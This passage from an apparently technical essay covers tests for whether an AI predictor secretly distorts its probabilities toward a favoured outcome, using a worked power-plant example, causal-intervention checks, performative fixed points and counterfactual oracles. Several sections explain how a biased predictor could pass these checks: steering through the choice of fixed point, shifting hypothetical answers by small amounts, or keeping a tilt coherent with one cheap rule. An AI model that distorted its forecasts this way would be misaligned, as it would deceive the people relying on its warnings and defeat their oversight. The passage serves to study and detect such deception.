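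They suggest that a drift test would have more power to detect beliefs that always move towards one particular state, but note that the tester would need to know which state. For a goal-driven distortion, the tester would have to name the favoured outcome before looking at the data.

The movement test can sometimes reject a single sequence. Augenblick and Rabin's bound gives an honest answer that starts at 0.20 at most a 5% chance of accumulating more than 2.18 of movement before the outcome is known. Each swing between 0.10 and 0.60 adds 0.25, so nine swings would be enough to reject the predictor, even if its answers were coherent on every occasion. Augenblick and Rabin recommend an ordinary test of averages for many sequences with smaller movements, once the total movement reaches 3. Honest answers would reach that total after 75 inspections or 19 known outcomes.

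### Innocent causes of drift

A predictor can fail this test by a statistically significant margin without having a goal. Augenblick and Rabin tested an algorithm that estimates each team's chance of winning during a baseball game, apparently from the results of earlier games in similar situations. Over 11,753 games, the movement in its estimates was 7% below their reduction in uncertainty, more than nine standard errors from equality. Nothing suggests that the algorithm favours a team. With 926,083 changes, even a tiny approximation error is statistically significant, so the tester needs to know the size of the drift as well as its significance, and needs reference predictors to compare it with.

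Approximation errors can also accumulate. Falck and colleagues point out that if a language model has a small chance of making a mistake at each step, a long sequence will probably contain one. With a 1% chance per step, 22% of 25-step sequences would contain a mistake, and 63% of 100-step sequences. They therefore used short sequences for most of their tests. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that such failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but argues that a model's predictions can still be close to a Bayesian reference.

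The tester should choose plants at random, because the way plants are chosen can itself cause drift. If engineers request inspections only when something looks wrong, 40% of the inspected components might be defective. A coherent predictor without information about how the engineers had chosen would then move from 0.20 to 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.30 on average, six times the tilted model's drift. Choosing plants with high answers also causes drift when the answers are noisy. Suppose a predictor returns 0.12 or 0.16 with equal probability where 0.14 is right. If the owner inspects only plants with answers above 0.15, the inspected plants all start at 0.16, and their answers will fall by 0.02 on average even if the inspections reveal nothing.

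Dropping closed plants from the sample can look like a tilt in the opposite direction. Suppose half of the expected shutdowns happen in the first six months, so 10% of plants have closed by then. A coherent predictor gives the remaining plants a probability of 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.11. If the tester asks only about plants still running, the average answer appears to fall from 0.20 to 0.11. Counting the closed plants as 1 brings the average back to 0.20. The deadline must also stay fixed, because "within a year" covers a different period in July than in January.

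Rounding can matter more than the tilt. If a predictor rounds to the nearest 0.05, the change between two answers can be off by 0.05. These errors mostly cancel across varied plants but not across identical ones. The tester should ask for more digits or use plants with a range of probabilities.

### How many plants a test needs

The table gives the number of independent plants at which the expected drift reaches two standard errors. With that many, the tester would still miss the drift about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about twice as many plants.

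| Evidence | Tilted model | Mechanism-biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Component inspected | 325 | no drift |
| Alarm sounds or doesn't | 150 | 120 |
| Outcome known | 81 | 64 |

Plants that share a supplier aren't independent, since one bad batch of components would raise the answers for all of them. For the same reason, Augenblick and Rabin group their data by event and by forecaster when calculating standard errors for human predictions.

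Detecting a tilt against rare harms takes far more data. Suppose a tilted model halved the odds of an explosion whose honest probability is 0.002. Detecting this from outcomes would take about 8,000 plants, of which about 16 would explode. Detecting it by inspecting components would take about four million plants, because a tilt against something so rare hardly changes the probability of a defect. The tester can pool different rare harms, since the expected change is zero for every honest answer, but even then detecting a halving would take about 16 harms.

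## Comparing answers about observing with answers about intervening

A tilted model lowers the probability of every shutdown world by the same factor, and a tester may need hundreds of plants to detect the tilt from the model's drift. The tester can avoid the wait by asking what would happen if somebody changed something at the plant. The joint table alone doesn't determine the answers, so even a coherent model can get them wrong.

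### Seeing and doing

Suppose the plant shuts down. Shutdowns are more common when the component is defective, so the probability of a defect rises from 0.20 to 0.60. Suppose instead that a court closes the plant in a dispute over its lease. The judge knew nothing about the component, so the probability of a defect stays at 0.20.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(C | H) is the probability of C after someone learns that H is true, and P(C | do(H)) is the probability of C after someone makes H true from outside.

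Working out the effect of an intervention requires knowing what causes what. A *causal graph* has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, here from C to H. The probability of a world is then a product with one factor per variable, which is the probability of that variable given its direct causes (Kang and Tian, 2012, *Inequality Constraints in Causal Models with Hidden Variables*). For the world with a defect and a shutdown, this is P(C) × P(H | C) = 0.20 × 0.60. Setting a variable by intervention removes its factor and leaves the others unchanged. Setting C leaves P(H | C), so P(H | do(C)) is 0.60, the same as after observing a defect. Setting H leaves only P(C), so P(C | do(H)) is 0.20.

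Observing and intervening also differ when two variables share a cause. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof for the extreme case, in which one cause completely determines both variables. Suppose two warning lights are wired to one sensor that is active 10% of the time. If one light is seen to be on, the other is certain to be on too. If an electrician rewires one light to stay on, the other is still on only 10% of the time.

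### Three constraints

The two kinds of answer constrain each other even if nobody knows the causal graph. For any x and y,

P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x).

Making x true changes nothing in cases where x would be true anyway, so these cases contribute P(x, y) to P(y | do(x)). The remaining cases have probability 1 − P(x), and anywhere from none to all of them could have y after the intervention. For the plant, P(H | do(C)) must therefore lie between 0.12 and 0.92, and P(H | do(not-C)) between 0.08 and 0.28.

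*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) lists these bounds under the heading "Bounds with no assumptions", though they do rely on the consistency condition, which is that setting something to the value it already has makes no difference. If the tester also assumes that a defect never prevents a shutdown, Tian and Pearl's tighter bounds put P(H | do(C)) at 0.20 or more and P(H | do(not-C)) at 0.20 or less.

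The bounds are a weak test because the observational answer P(y | x) always lies between them. A predictor that treated every "do" as "given" would never violate them.

*Adjustment* gives an exact value instead of a range. If z stands for the common causes of x and y, then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(z) × P(y | x, z), summed over the values of z.

One of Potash's test items describes 500 batteries from an older and a newer production line. Technicians chose slow or fast charging for each battery. Of the slow-charged batteries, 59.8% kept more than 80% of their capacity, but technicians had used slow charging mostly on the newer line. Among slow-charged batteries, the rate was 20.4% on the older line and 78.1% on the newer one. The older line made 44.2% of all the batteries, so if every battery were slow-charged, the expected rate would be 0.442 × 0.204 + 0.558 × 0.781 = 0.526. This calculation requires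 an agreed causal graph in which the production line is the only common cause of charging method and capacity retention, and the charging method doesn't affect which line a battery came from.

The *unchanged-cause rule* requires less agreement. Intervening on an effect leaves the probability of its cause where it was:

P(C | do(H)) = P(C | do(not-H)) = P(C).

The tester only needs to know that H doesn't cause C, directly or through other variables. Hidden common causes of H and C don't matter, because the intervention cuts every arrow into H. One of the equations Kang and Tian derive covers this case, where a cause and an effect share a hidden common cause. The order of events usually shows the direction of causation; for example, a shutdown next spring can't make the component defective today.

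### What the biased models answer

To ask about do(not-H), the tester needs an intervention that rules out a shutdown without affecting the component. Suppose a rented production line will take over if anything fails, so the plant can't shut down this year. Two worlds remain, one where the component is defective, with probability 0.20, and one where it is sound, with probability 0.80.

A tilted model may reweight whatever distribution a question calls for. Under the intervention, both remaining worlds are free of shutdowns and get the same weight, so the model returns the untilted 0.20 for C. Without the intervention, it returns 0.156. The component is the same in both cases, so the 0.044 difference breaks the unchanged-cause rule, although the model passes every test on its observational answers. The test works because the intervention fixes the outcome in advance, so the bias can't change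 the interventional answer.

The table compares this model with four other predictors. One tilts the plant's table once and then treats the result as an ordinary causal model. Another has no bias but confuses intervening with observing.

| Question | Honest | Tilts every distribution | Tilts once | Mechanism-biased | Confuses doing with seeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, nobody intervenes | 0.200 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
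| C under do(not-H) | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.156 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| C under do(H) | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.156 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| H under do(C) | 0.600 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| H under do(not-C) | 0.100 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.050 | 0.100 |

The mechanism-biased model, which misstates only how likely a shutdown is given its causes, passes. Its error is in P(H | C), the factor that drops out when we intervene to set H. The model that tilts once also passes. Both are causal models with wrong probabilities, and the constraints hold for every causal model. Interventional questions can therefore expose a bias only if the network applies it separately to each question. There is no evidence on whether a biased network would do that.

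A strong enough tilt also breaks the bounds, which can be detected without agreeing on a graph. For the model that tilts every distribution, the upper bound on C under do(not-H) is 0.089 + 0.111 = 0.200, exactly its answer. *Approximate Causal Effect Identification under Weak Confounding* (2023) proves that an answer can reach the upper bound only if the outcome would follow in every case that the intervention changes. Here, every plant that would otherwise have shut down would need to have a defective component, but the model's own answer for C given H is 0.60. If the tilt cut the odds of a shutdown to a quarter instead of a half, the upper bound would be 0.153, and the answer of 0.20 would be impossible under any graph.

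The tester can also include the intervention in the world itself, for example by letting a fair coin decide whether the plant gets the rented line. *A Primer on Causal Analysis* (2018) explains that learning the value of a randomly assigned variable is equivalent to setting it, so ordinary conditional questions are enough. A model that halves the weight of every shutdown world in a table that includes the coin gives C a probability of 0.20 if the coin lands heads and the line arrives, and 0.156 if it lands tails. It also gives heads a probability of 0.526, because heads prevents shutdowns, and the tester can easily check this against the known value of 0.5.

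When the harm is rare, the tester should ask about a cause that nearly guarantees it. Halving the odds of the explosion lowers the answer for C only from 0.2000 to 0.1996, so a gas leak beside a lit furnace would be a better choice. If such a leak has a probability of 0.001 and leads to an explosion 90% of the time, the tilted model would give it a probability of 0.00055 if nobody intervened, but 0.001 if the operator had flooded the hall with nitrogen to prevent any explosion.

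### Results from language models

Potash gave his seven models five count tables like the one for the batteries. For each charging method, he compared the model's direct answer about the intervention with the adjustment computed from the model's own other answers. For five models, the average gap was at most 0.002 in log-odds. The other two, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3, made one mistake each, on the same table. DeepSeek returned 0.6735 where the right answer was 0.605, and GLM returned 0.375 where it was 0.275. Both wrong answers matched the observational rates to every digit reported. All the answers used in the adjustment were right, so each model had the information it needed and confused intervening with observing only when asked about the intervention directly.

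In log-odds, DeepSeek's mistake was 0.30 and GLM's was 0.46. The tilted model's gap for C is 0.31, so a single gap of this size is no evidence of a goal. The direction of the gaps is more informative, because a predictor that confuses intervening with observing raises its answer for C under do(H) and lowers it under do(not-H), whereas the tilted model's answer rises by the same amount under both.

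The test used only five tables, and it was easy in one respect because the prompt gave complete counts and named the only common cause. No published work seems to test the unchanged-cause rule on a language model. CLadder, an earlier benchmark of causal questions, scores whether answers are correct rather than whether they agree with each other.

The Scientist AI design includes a related rule. Bengio and colleagues require that when a question specifies an intervention on a published prediction, the Predictor changes its answers about the future but not the past. They suggest training it on questions in do-notation generated from sampled causal graphs. A tester could then ask the Predictor the same kind of question about shutdowns and components.

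### Axioms for counterfactual answers

A *counterfactual* question is about what would have happened in one particular case. For example, after a plant with a defective component shuts down, its owner wants to know whether the plant would have stayed open with a sound one. Nobody can run that experiment, so a tester has to check whether the answers have the right structure.

In *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023), Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues built such checks from three properties. Galles and Pearl proved in 1998 that these properties hold in every causal model, and Halpern proved the same year that no others are needed.

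- Effectiveness: a variable that somebody sets to a value takes that value. P(H | do(H)) must be 1.
- Composition: setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. If the component is already defective, making it defective must leave the probability of a shutdown at 0.60. This is the same idea as the consistency condition behind the bounds.
- Reversibility: if setting A to a gives B the value b, and setting B to b gives A the value a, then A and B have those values without any intervention. In systems without feedback loops, this follows from composition.

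Monteiro and colleagues applied the checks to models that redraw a picture as it would have looked if one of its causes had been different. For composition, they repeatedly request a picture with nothing changed and measure how far it drifts from the original. For reversibility, they change a cause, change it back and compare the result with the original. For effectiveness, they use a separate program to identify the cause from the new picture. They warn that this program may rely on misleading cues if two causes usually occur together, and that a picture has to return to its original state only if the process that produced it can be run backwards.

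*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) proposes a stricter test of composition, which compares making several interventions one after another with making them all at once. A tester could do this in words by asking about one plant that replaces the component and then changes its supplier, and another that does both on the same day.

These checks are easy to pass for the wrong reason. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a model that always returned the original picture would score perfectly on composition and reversibility. Similarly, a predictor that ignored interventions would pass the unchanged-cause test. The tester should therefore include questions whose correct answers change with the intervention, such as H under do(C) and under do(not-C). A mechanism-biased model would satisfy all three axioms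 because it is a causal model.

### Wrong graphs and hidden common causes

A gap between observational and interventional answers can also come from the tester's mistake. Suppose a quarter of plants have poor maintenance, which makes both defects and shutdowns more likely. With a defective component, a poorly maintained plant shuts down 70% of the time and any other plant 30%. Three quarters of defective components are at poorly maintained plants, so the probability of a shutdown given a defect is 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60, as before. But if someone made the component defective at a randomly chosen plant, the probability of a shutdown would be only 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.40. A tester who left maintenance out of the graph would expect 0.60 here too, and might conclude that an honest predictor was understating the danger.

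The predictor's answers may also reflect a different causal graph. Bengio and colleagues note that their framework can't distinguish a causal model in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds from one with the direction reversed. A predictor that gave a 10% chance to H causing C would average over the two graphs and return 0.19 for C under do(not-H) and 0.24 under do(H). Clear dates in the questions remove most of this uncertainty. For example, a later shutdown can't affect whether "the component is defective today", but it can affect whether "the component is defective at the end of the year".

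Researchers have begun to train *causal foundation models*, networks that learn from synthetic datasets generated by many invented causal models and then estimate the effects of interventions in a new dataset. The choice of invented models acts as a prior. According to *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026), this prior can bias the estimates if it doesn't match the process that produced the data. An unsuitable prior could therefore make a network understate the effect of a defect even if the network had no goal.

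Often the data don't determine a single answer. Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, observe that most causal foundation models work only when the data do determine one. They train a model that returns a distribution covering the whole range of answers the data allow. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) describes a network that predicts a lower and an upper bound for a given strength of hidden common causes. If a tester doesn't know the common causes, the fair test is whether a predictor's answer falls inside such a range.

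A tester can sometimes tell that a graph is wrong from the predictor's observational answers alone. Suppose a lottery assigns each plant to supplier A or supplier B, and the tester's graph has the supplier affecting shutdowns only through the component. The predictor gives "defective and shut down" a probability of 0.70 for plants with supplier A, and "defective and still running" a probability of 0.60 for plants with supplier B. Under that graph, if every plant had a defective component, at least 70% would shut down and at least 60% would keep running, which is impossible because the two shares total more than 100%. Kang and Tian discuss a general inequality of this kind, due to Pearl, which holds under such a graph even if hidden causes affect both the component and the shutdown. If the predictor's answers violate it, the tester has to drop the graph before using it to judge any answer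 about interventions.

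## Predictions that influence their own outcome

The interventions considered so far came from courts, electricians and plant owners. Publishing a forecast is also an intervention, because people read it and act on it. Asking about C avoids this complication, but the plant's owner wants to know about H and can change H by acting on the answer.

Suppose the owner, who inspects when the forecast exceeds 0.15, also replaces any defective component. An inspected plant then has a sound component and a 0.10 chance of shutting down. If the predictor publishes 0.20, the chance without an inspection, the owner inspects and the chance falls to 0.10. If it publishes 0.10, nobody inspects and the chance stays at 0.20. No other forecast would be correct either, because any forecast above 0.15 leads to a chance of 0.10 and any other forecast leads to a chance of 0.20.

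*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. In the paper's example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to an applicant who seems likely to default, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

### Forecasts that are right once published

Let f(q) be the probability of an event after someone publishes q as its probability. The published forecast is accurate if f(q) = q, which makes q a *fixed point* of f.

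In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy. According to a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), also called *Performative Prediction*, the reply came in 1954 from Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied how election forecasts affect voters. These three economists showed that a fixed point exists whenever f is continuous. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1. A continuous curve that starts on or above the line f(q) = q and ends on or below it must meet the line.

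The inspection rule has no fixed point because f jumps from 0.20 to 0.10 at the threshold. If the owner instead inspected no plants at a forecast of 0.10, all of them at 0.20, and a linearly increasing share in between, f(q) would be 0.30 − q in that range, and a forecast of 0.15 would be right.

Continuity guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be several. Leave inspections aside, and suppose that customers and lenders read the forecast and take their business away from a plant they expect to close. If nobody publishes a forecast, the chance of a shutdown is 0.20, as before. If somebody publishes q, it is

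f(q) = 0.1 + 0.8(3q² − 2q³).

| Published q | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of shutdown f(q) | 0.100 | 0.122 | 0.183 | 0.273 | 0.382 | 0.500 | 0.618 | 0.727 | 0.817 | 0.878 | 0.900 |

Subtracting q and factoring gives f(q) − q = −1.6(q − 0.5)(q² − q + 0.125), so the fixed points are 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854. The next table gives one possible set of linked answers for each fixed point.

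| Published forecast for H | C | H given C | H given not-C | C given H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.146 | 0.200 | 0.490 | 0.060 | 0.671 |
| 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.425 | 0.320 |
| 0.854 | 0.200 | 0.950 | 0.830 | 0.222 |

Each row comes from a joint distribution, so it passes every coherence check. It also matches the records. Inspectors would find 20% of components defective in all three cases, and if the predictor published 0.854 for many such plants, about 85% of them would shut down. But publishing 0.854 would lead to 71 more shutdowns per hundred plants than publishing 0.146.

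A preference for shutdowns could therefore affect the forecast entirely through the choice of fixed point. This would not count as a goal-driven distortion in the sense used so far, because the evidence supports each of the three forecasts once that forecast is public, and it doesn't determine which one to publish.

This choice exists only where readers react strongly. If a change in the published number always changes the probability of the event by at most some fixed fraction, less than 1, of that change, there is exactly one fixed point. Here the slope of f is 4.8q(1 − q), which reaches 1.2 at q = 0.5, so the condition fails.

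### What accuracy scores reward

Training for accuracy does not settle the choice, because the Brier score rewards honest forecasts only if the forecast has no effect on the event. When it does, the expected penalty for publishing q is f(q)(1 − q)² + (1 − f(q))q². For the plant, this is 0.25 at the middle fixed point and 0.125 at the other two. It falls to 0.097 if the predictor publishes 0.03, although the chance of a shutdown is then 0.10. Publishing 0.97 scores equally well. A predictor trained to minimise its error after publication would misreport the risk, because extreme forecasts make the outcome easier to predict.

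Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of improving such a score, learning and steering. If the chance of a shutdown stayed at 0.5, moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.146 would raise the penalty from 0.25 to 0.375. The penalty falls to 0.125 only because the forecast changes that chance, so the whole gain comes from steering.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule there is a situation with a single fixed point (a report that matches the probabilities it brings about) in which some other report scores better. They tested the Brier score on 948 random situations with five possible outcomes, and the best-scoring report was at an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the probabilities it brought about.

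For yes-or-no questions, they show how to design a scoring rule whose best report is as close to a fixed point as the designer likes, provided there is a known limit on how steeply f can change. This is impossible with three or more outcomes. Even the specially designed rule favours either the highest or the lowest fixed point. In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A predictor choosing among these by its Brier score would never pick 0.6. The other two tie, with an expected penalty of 0.09 each, so a slight preference about the bank would decide between them.

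A different procedure reaches fixed points without rewarding the forecaster for steering the outcome. Each time, the forecaster publishes a number, observes how often the event happens, and publishes that rate next. Starting from 0.20, the plant's forecasts would go to 0.183, then 0.171, and settle at 0.146. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that many learning algorithms also end up at such points, including any whose average excess loss over the best single model in hindsight shrinks to zero.

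Oesterheld and colleagues consider this kind of procedure safer because the choice of fixed point depends on where the process starts, not on a goal. But if the plant's first forecast were 0.49, later ones would settle at 0.146, and if it were 0.51, they would settle at 0.854, so whoever sets the first forecast decides what happens to most of the plants. The data collected afterwards would not reveal this, because they would agree with whichever forecast the process settled on.

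### Answering as if nobody will read the answer

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes removing the influence altogether with a *counterfactual oracle*, an AI system that answers questions as if nobody would read the answers. Occasionally, at random, the operators hide an answer from everyone, and an automatic process waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Whenever people do see the answer, the reward is zero whatever happens. The oracle can therefore earn a reward only when nobody sees its answer, so it does best by giving the probability of the outcome given that its answer is hidden.

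In one experiment, researchers trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 after the network published 6. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

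This error can be acceptable, or even useful. The owner with an inspection threshold needs the counterfactual answer, 0.20, because it is the risk of doing nothing. The warning leads to inspections, which reduce shutdowns to 10% of plants. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point, that people who ask about future risks want warnings that prevent the predicted outcome.

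The method also avoids a choice among fixed points, because there is only one probability for the case where nobody reads the forecast. However, some plants have to go without a warning so that the automatic process can learn what happens to them, which may be unacceptable if the event is an explosion. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that hides answers only inside the model the system uses for planning, but the system then depends on that model being right about a case that never occurs. The operators also can't ask a second oracle the same question when they hide the first one's answer, because the first would then predict a world in which people had read the second's answer.

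A tester has to score a counterfactual oracle on its hidden answers, because an honest oracle would look badly calibrated if it were judged by what happens after its answers are published.

### Asking about every possible forecast

Fornasiere and colleagues at LawZero describe another approach, which accounts for the effect of publication. It trains the Predictor only on hypothetical questions, which ask how likely an event would be if the Predictor were to output q, for several values of q. The Predictor thus estimates the curve f, and its training never rewards it for where on the curve the world ends up.

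The wording has to make clear that q is set by intervention, written do(published answer = q) in causal-model notation. Someone who learned that a good predictor had published 0.80 for the plant would take this as evidence that something was wrong with the plant. Under the intervention, the number might have been published for any reason, so only readers' reactions to it should affect the answer. These reactions come after C, so the answers for C should be 0.20 at every value of q.

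Bengio and colleagues argue that this treatment removes the ambiguity from the Predictor's training target, because each hypothetical question has one right answer even when f has three fixed points. The ambiguity appears only afterwards, when the Scaffold chooses which number to release. They suggest setting up toy situations in which predictions influence outcomes and adding the results to the Predictor's data, to teach it about the effects of its own answers.

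Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem. The plant shows how accurate the answers need to be. Between the lowest and highest fixed points, the curve f stays within 0.027 of the line f(q) = q. If the Predictor's answers were all too low by 0.03, two of the three fixed points would vanish, leaving only one at 0.087. If they were all too high by 0.03, only one at 0.913 would remain. An honest Scaffold would publish the only consistent answer, and the actual chance of a shutdown would be 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second.

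An error of 0.03 would be unremarkable in many of the language models tested for coherence. A Predictor with a preference could therefore decide the outcome by slightly shifting its hypothetical answers, even if it does not choose among the fixed points itself. The shifted answers could still be coherent at every q.

### Leaving the choice to a stated rule

In Bengio and colleagues' design, the Scaffold should release a number that the Predictor would still give after accounting for the effect of releasing it. This is the fixed-point condition, with the Predictor's own estimate in place of f. When several numbers qualify, the Scaffold must choose by explicit criteria that people can audit. One acceptable criterion is to prefer the number with the lowest predicted probability of a specified harm. Fornasiere and colleagues mention choosing the prediction that commits least about the future,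 a rule that ignores consequences.

These two rules give very different results for the plant. If shutdown is the specified harm, the first selects a forecast of 0.146. The second selects the least committal forecast, 0.5, after which half the plants shut down. Even a rule that ignores consequences affects the outcome, so it helps to state the rule, because people can then see it and object to it.

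The Guardrail limits the damage if its designers have specified the right harm. Publishing 0.854 would raise the log-odds of a shutdown by 3.1 compared with publishing nothing, so a Guardrail set to prevent shutdowns would normally withhold that answer. It wouldn't withhold it if the designers had listed only explosions, for example, and a competitor stood to gain from the closures. Another weakness is that both the Guardrail and the first rule rely on the Predictor's own harm estimates.

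If there is no fixed point, Bengio and colleagues would let the Scaffold release the number that comes closest to meeting the condition. With the owner's inspection threshold, publishing 0.15 triggers no inspection, and the actual chance is 0.20, an error of 0.05. Publishing 0.151 triggers an inspection, and the actual chance is 0.10, an error of 0.051. The Scaffold would therefore release 0.15, and the defective components would stay in place because of a 0.001 difference in error.

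Other situations have a range of fixed points. Bengio and colleagues describe a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. If the published forecast of a move to the right is between 0.25 and 0.75, the marker moves right with exactly that probability, so every forecast in this range is correct. A predictor could publish 0.75 whenever the marker was left of some target and 0.25 whenever it was right of it. This would bring the marker to the target and hold it nearby, while the forecasts stayed perfectly calibrated.

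They show that a Predictor that treats mirror-image futures alike, as their consequence-invariance condition requires, couldn't steer the marker towards a target on one side of the starting point. It could still hold the marker at the starting point, because that policy is its own mirror image.

### Testing for a favoured outcome

A tester can look for such choices by mapping the curve for many questions and comparing it with what the system publishes. Unlike the earlier tests, this one has to include the Scaffold, which makes the final choice. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

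1. For each question, ask in separate sessions how likely the event would be if the published forecast were 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1, and if there were no forecast.
2. Check each set of linked answers for coherence, and check that answers about the past don't change with q.
3. Find where the estimated curve crosses the line f(q) = q. In the table for the plant, f(q) − q is positive at 0.1, negative at 0.2, zero at 0.5, positive at 0.8 and negative at 0.9, which locates all three crossings.
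4. Check that the published forecast is at one of the crossings, or that the system published the counterfactual answer if that is its stated policy.
5. Across all the questions with more than one crossing, look at which one the system chose and which outcome that choice made more likely.

The fourth step would catch a predictor that published 0.03 to improve its Brier score, because the predictor should itself put the chance after publishing 0.03 at 0.10. The step is much weaker in the middle of the range, where a tolerance of 0.03 would pass any forecast for the plant between 0.09 and 0.91. Checking outcomes wouldn't help much either. If the system published 0.30, the actual rate would be 0.273, and it would take about 1,100 plants for the difference to reach two standard errors. Averaging each answer over many sessions would reduce random error, but in cases like this one a predictor can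 still choose almost any forecast within a wide range.

The fifth step must distinguish a preference about outcomes from a habit of choosing high or low numbers. The tester can use the same balanced design as the test of stated stakes, in which the high fixed point favours a named outcome in half of the questions and the low one favours it in the rest. If the choices were independent of each other and unrelated to the named outcome, they would favour it in 28 or more of 40 questions only 0.8% of the time.

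If the Scaffold follows a stated rule, the tester can instead check each choice against that rule. A rule that prefers less harmful outcomes will produce a consistent pattern by design, so only departures from the rule are suspicious. Even without departures, the Predictor can still influence the result by shifting its hypothetical answers, as in the example where an error of 0.03 removed two fixed points.

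To detect this, the tester needs situations where f is known. For example, volunteers could play a game in which they see a randomly assigned forecast of how many of them will choose a certain option. The tester can then measure f directly from their choices, although an estimate within 0.03 at one value of q takes about 1,100 players. The tester can compare the Predictor's hypothetical answers with the measured curve and see whether its errors tend to remove the fixed points that are bad for one kind of outcome. The games have to differ from the toy situations in the training data, and they would not detect a Predictor that steers only when the stakes are real.

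## Whether keeping a distortion coherent is costly

People who lie have to remember what they said and invent further lies to fit it. A predictor that understated the risk of a shutdown would seem to have a harder version of this problem, because a tester can ask about anything linked to shutdowns. The spot distortion failed seven of the ten checks, and each repair made another check fail. If a predictor had to repair thousands of answers one at a time, it might be unable to keep its distortion coherent, and passing many coherence checks would then be good evidence of honesty.

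Several papers rely on some form of this argument. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on ethical reasoning in language models, measures a situation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that reproduces its behaviour under every intervention. It argues that a falsehood makes the program longer, because keeping it consistent takes a special rule for each simulated future. Bengio and colleagues write that the constraints that make their Predictor accurate also "make coordinated deception costly". However, *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016), a review of logical theories of lying, lists as an open question how much computation it takes to reason about a strategy of deception, and whether this stops anyone from using one.

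### One rule for every answer

For a tilted model, the cost is easy to work out. Write w for the weight that the model gives to a world, which in the plant example is 0.5 if the plant shuts down and 1 if it doesn't. Let P be the honest probabilities and Q the tilted ones. To get Q(y | x), add up P × w over the worlds where x and y are both true, and divide by the same sum over all the worlds where x is true. The first sum equals P(x and y) times the average weight of those worlds, written E[w | x, y]. The second equals P(x) times E[w | x]. Dividing one by the other gives

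Q(y | x) = P(y | x) × E[w | x, y] / E[w | x].

A defective component (C) leads to a shutdown 60% of the time, so the average weight given C is 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 1 = 0.70. The average weight over all worlds is 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 1 = 0.90. The tilted probability that the component is defective is therefore 0.20 × 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.156, which matches the tilted table.

The predictor can calculate this without the table or its other answers. The average weight in any context is 1 − P(H)/2, so it needs only three honest forecasts: the probability of y, the probability of a shutdown given x and y, and the probability of a shutdown given x. Each answer therefore takes three inferences instead of one, whether there are four worlds or 2 × 10⁹⁰, and however many linked questions the tester asks. Asking the questions in separate sessions doesn't help the tester, because the weights are the same in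 every session and the predictor doesn't need to remember its earlier answers.

The extra program is also short. Turning a program for the honest answers into one for the tilted answers requires adding only the formula, a definition of "shutdown" and the number 0.5. *Narration-of-Thought* counts the need for a special rule for each future against a falsehood, but here one rule covers all of them.

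The formula can express any coherent table that gives no probability to worlds the honest table rules out, including tables whose weights depend on more than one outcome. The mechanism-biased model, for example, has weights of 0.5 for both shutdown worlds, 1.75 for a defect without a shutdown and about 1.06 for neither. This model takes somewhat more computation, because the predictor has to estimate C and H jointly in each context.

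The tilted answers are incoherent only to the extent that the network's estimates are wrong. Suppose it estimates P(H | C) as 0.62 instead of 0.60 and P(H) as 0.18 instead of 0.20. Its answer for C becomes 0.20 × 0.69 / 0.91 = 0.152 instead of 0.156, so two errors of 0.02 produce an error of 0.004. The arbitrage profit can't exceed the largest error in any answer, and 0.004 is well within ordinary incoherence.

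Strong tilts are more fragile because they can magnify small inconsistencies in the network's probabilities. Suppose the weight on shutdowns is 0.1, and the network reaches an honest shutdown probability of 0.94 by one route and 0.96 by another. The tilted answers are 0.610 and 0.706, so a gap of 0.02 has grown to almost 0.10. A tester who suspects a strong tilt should therefore ask linked questions in contexts where the harm is close to certain.

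### Where the burden is real

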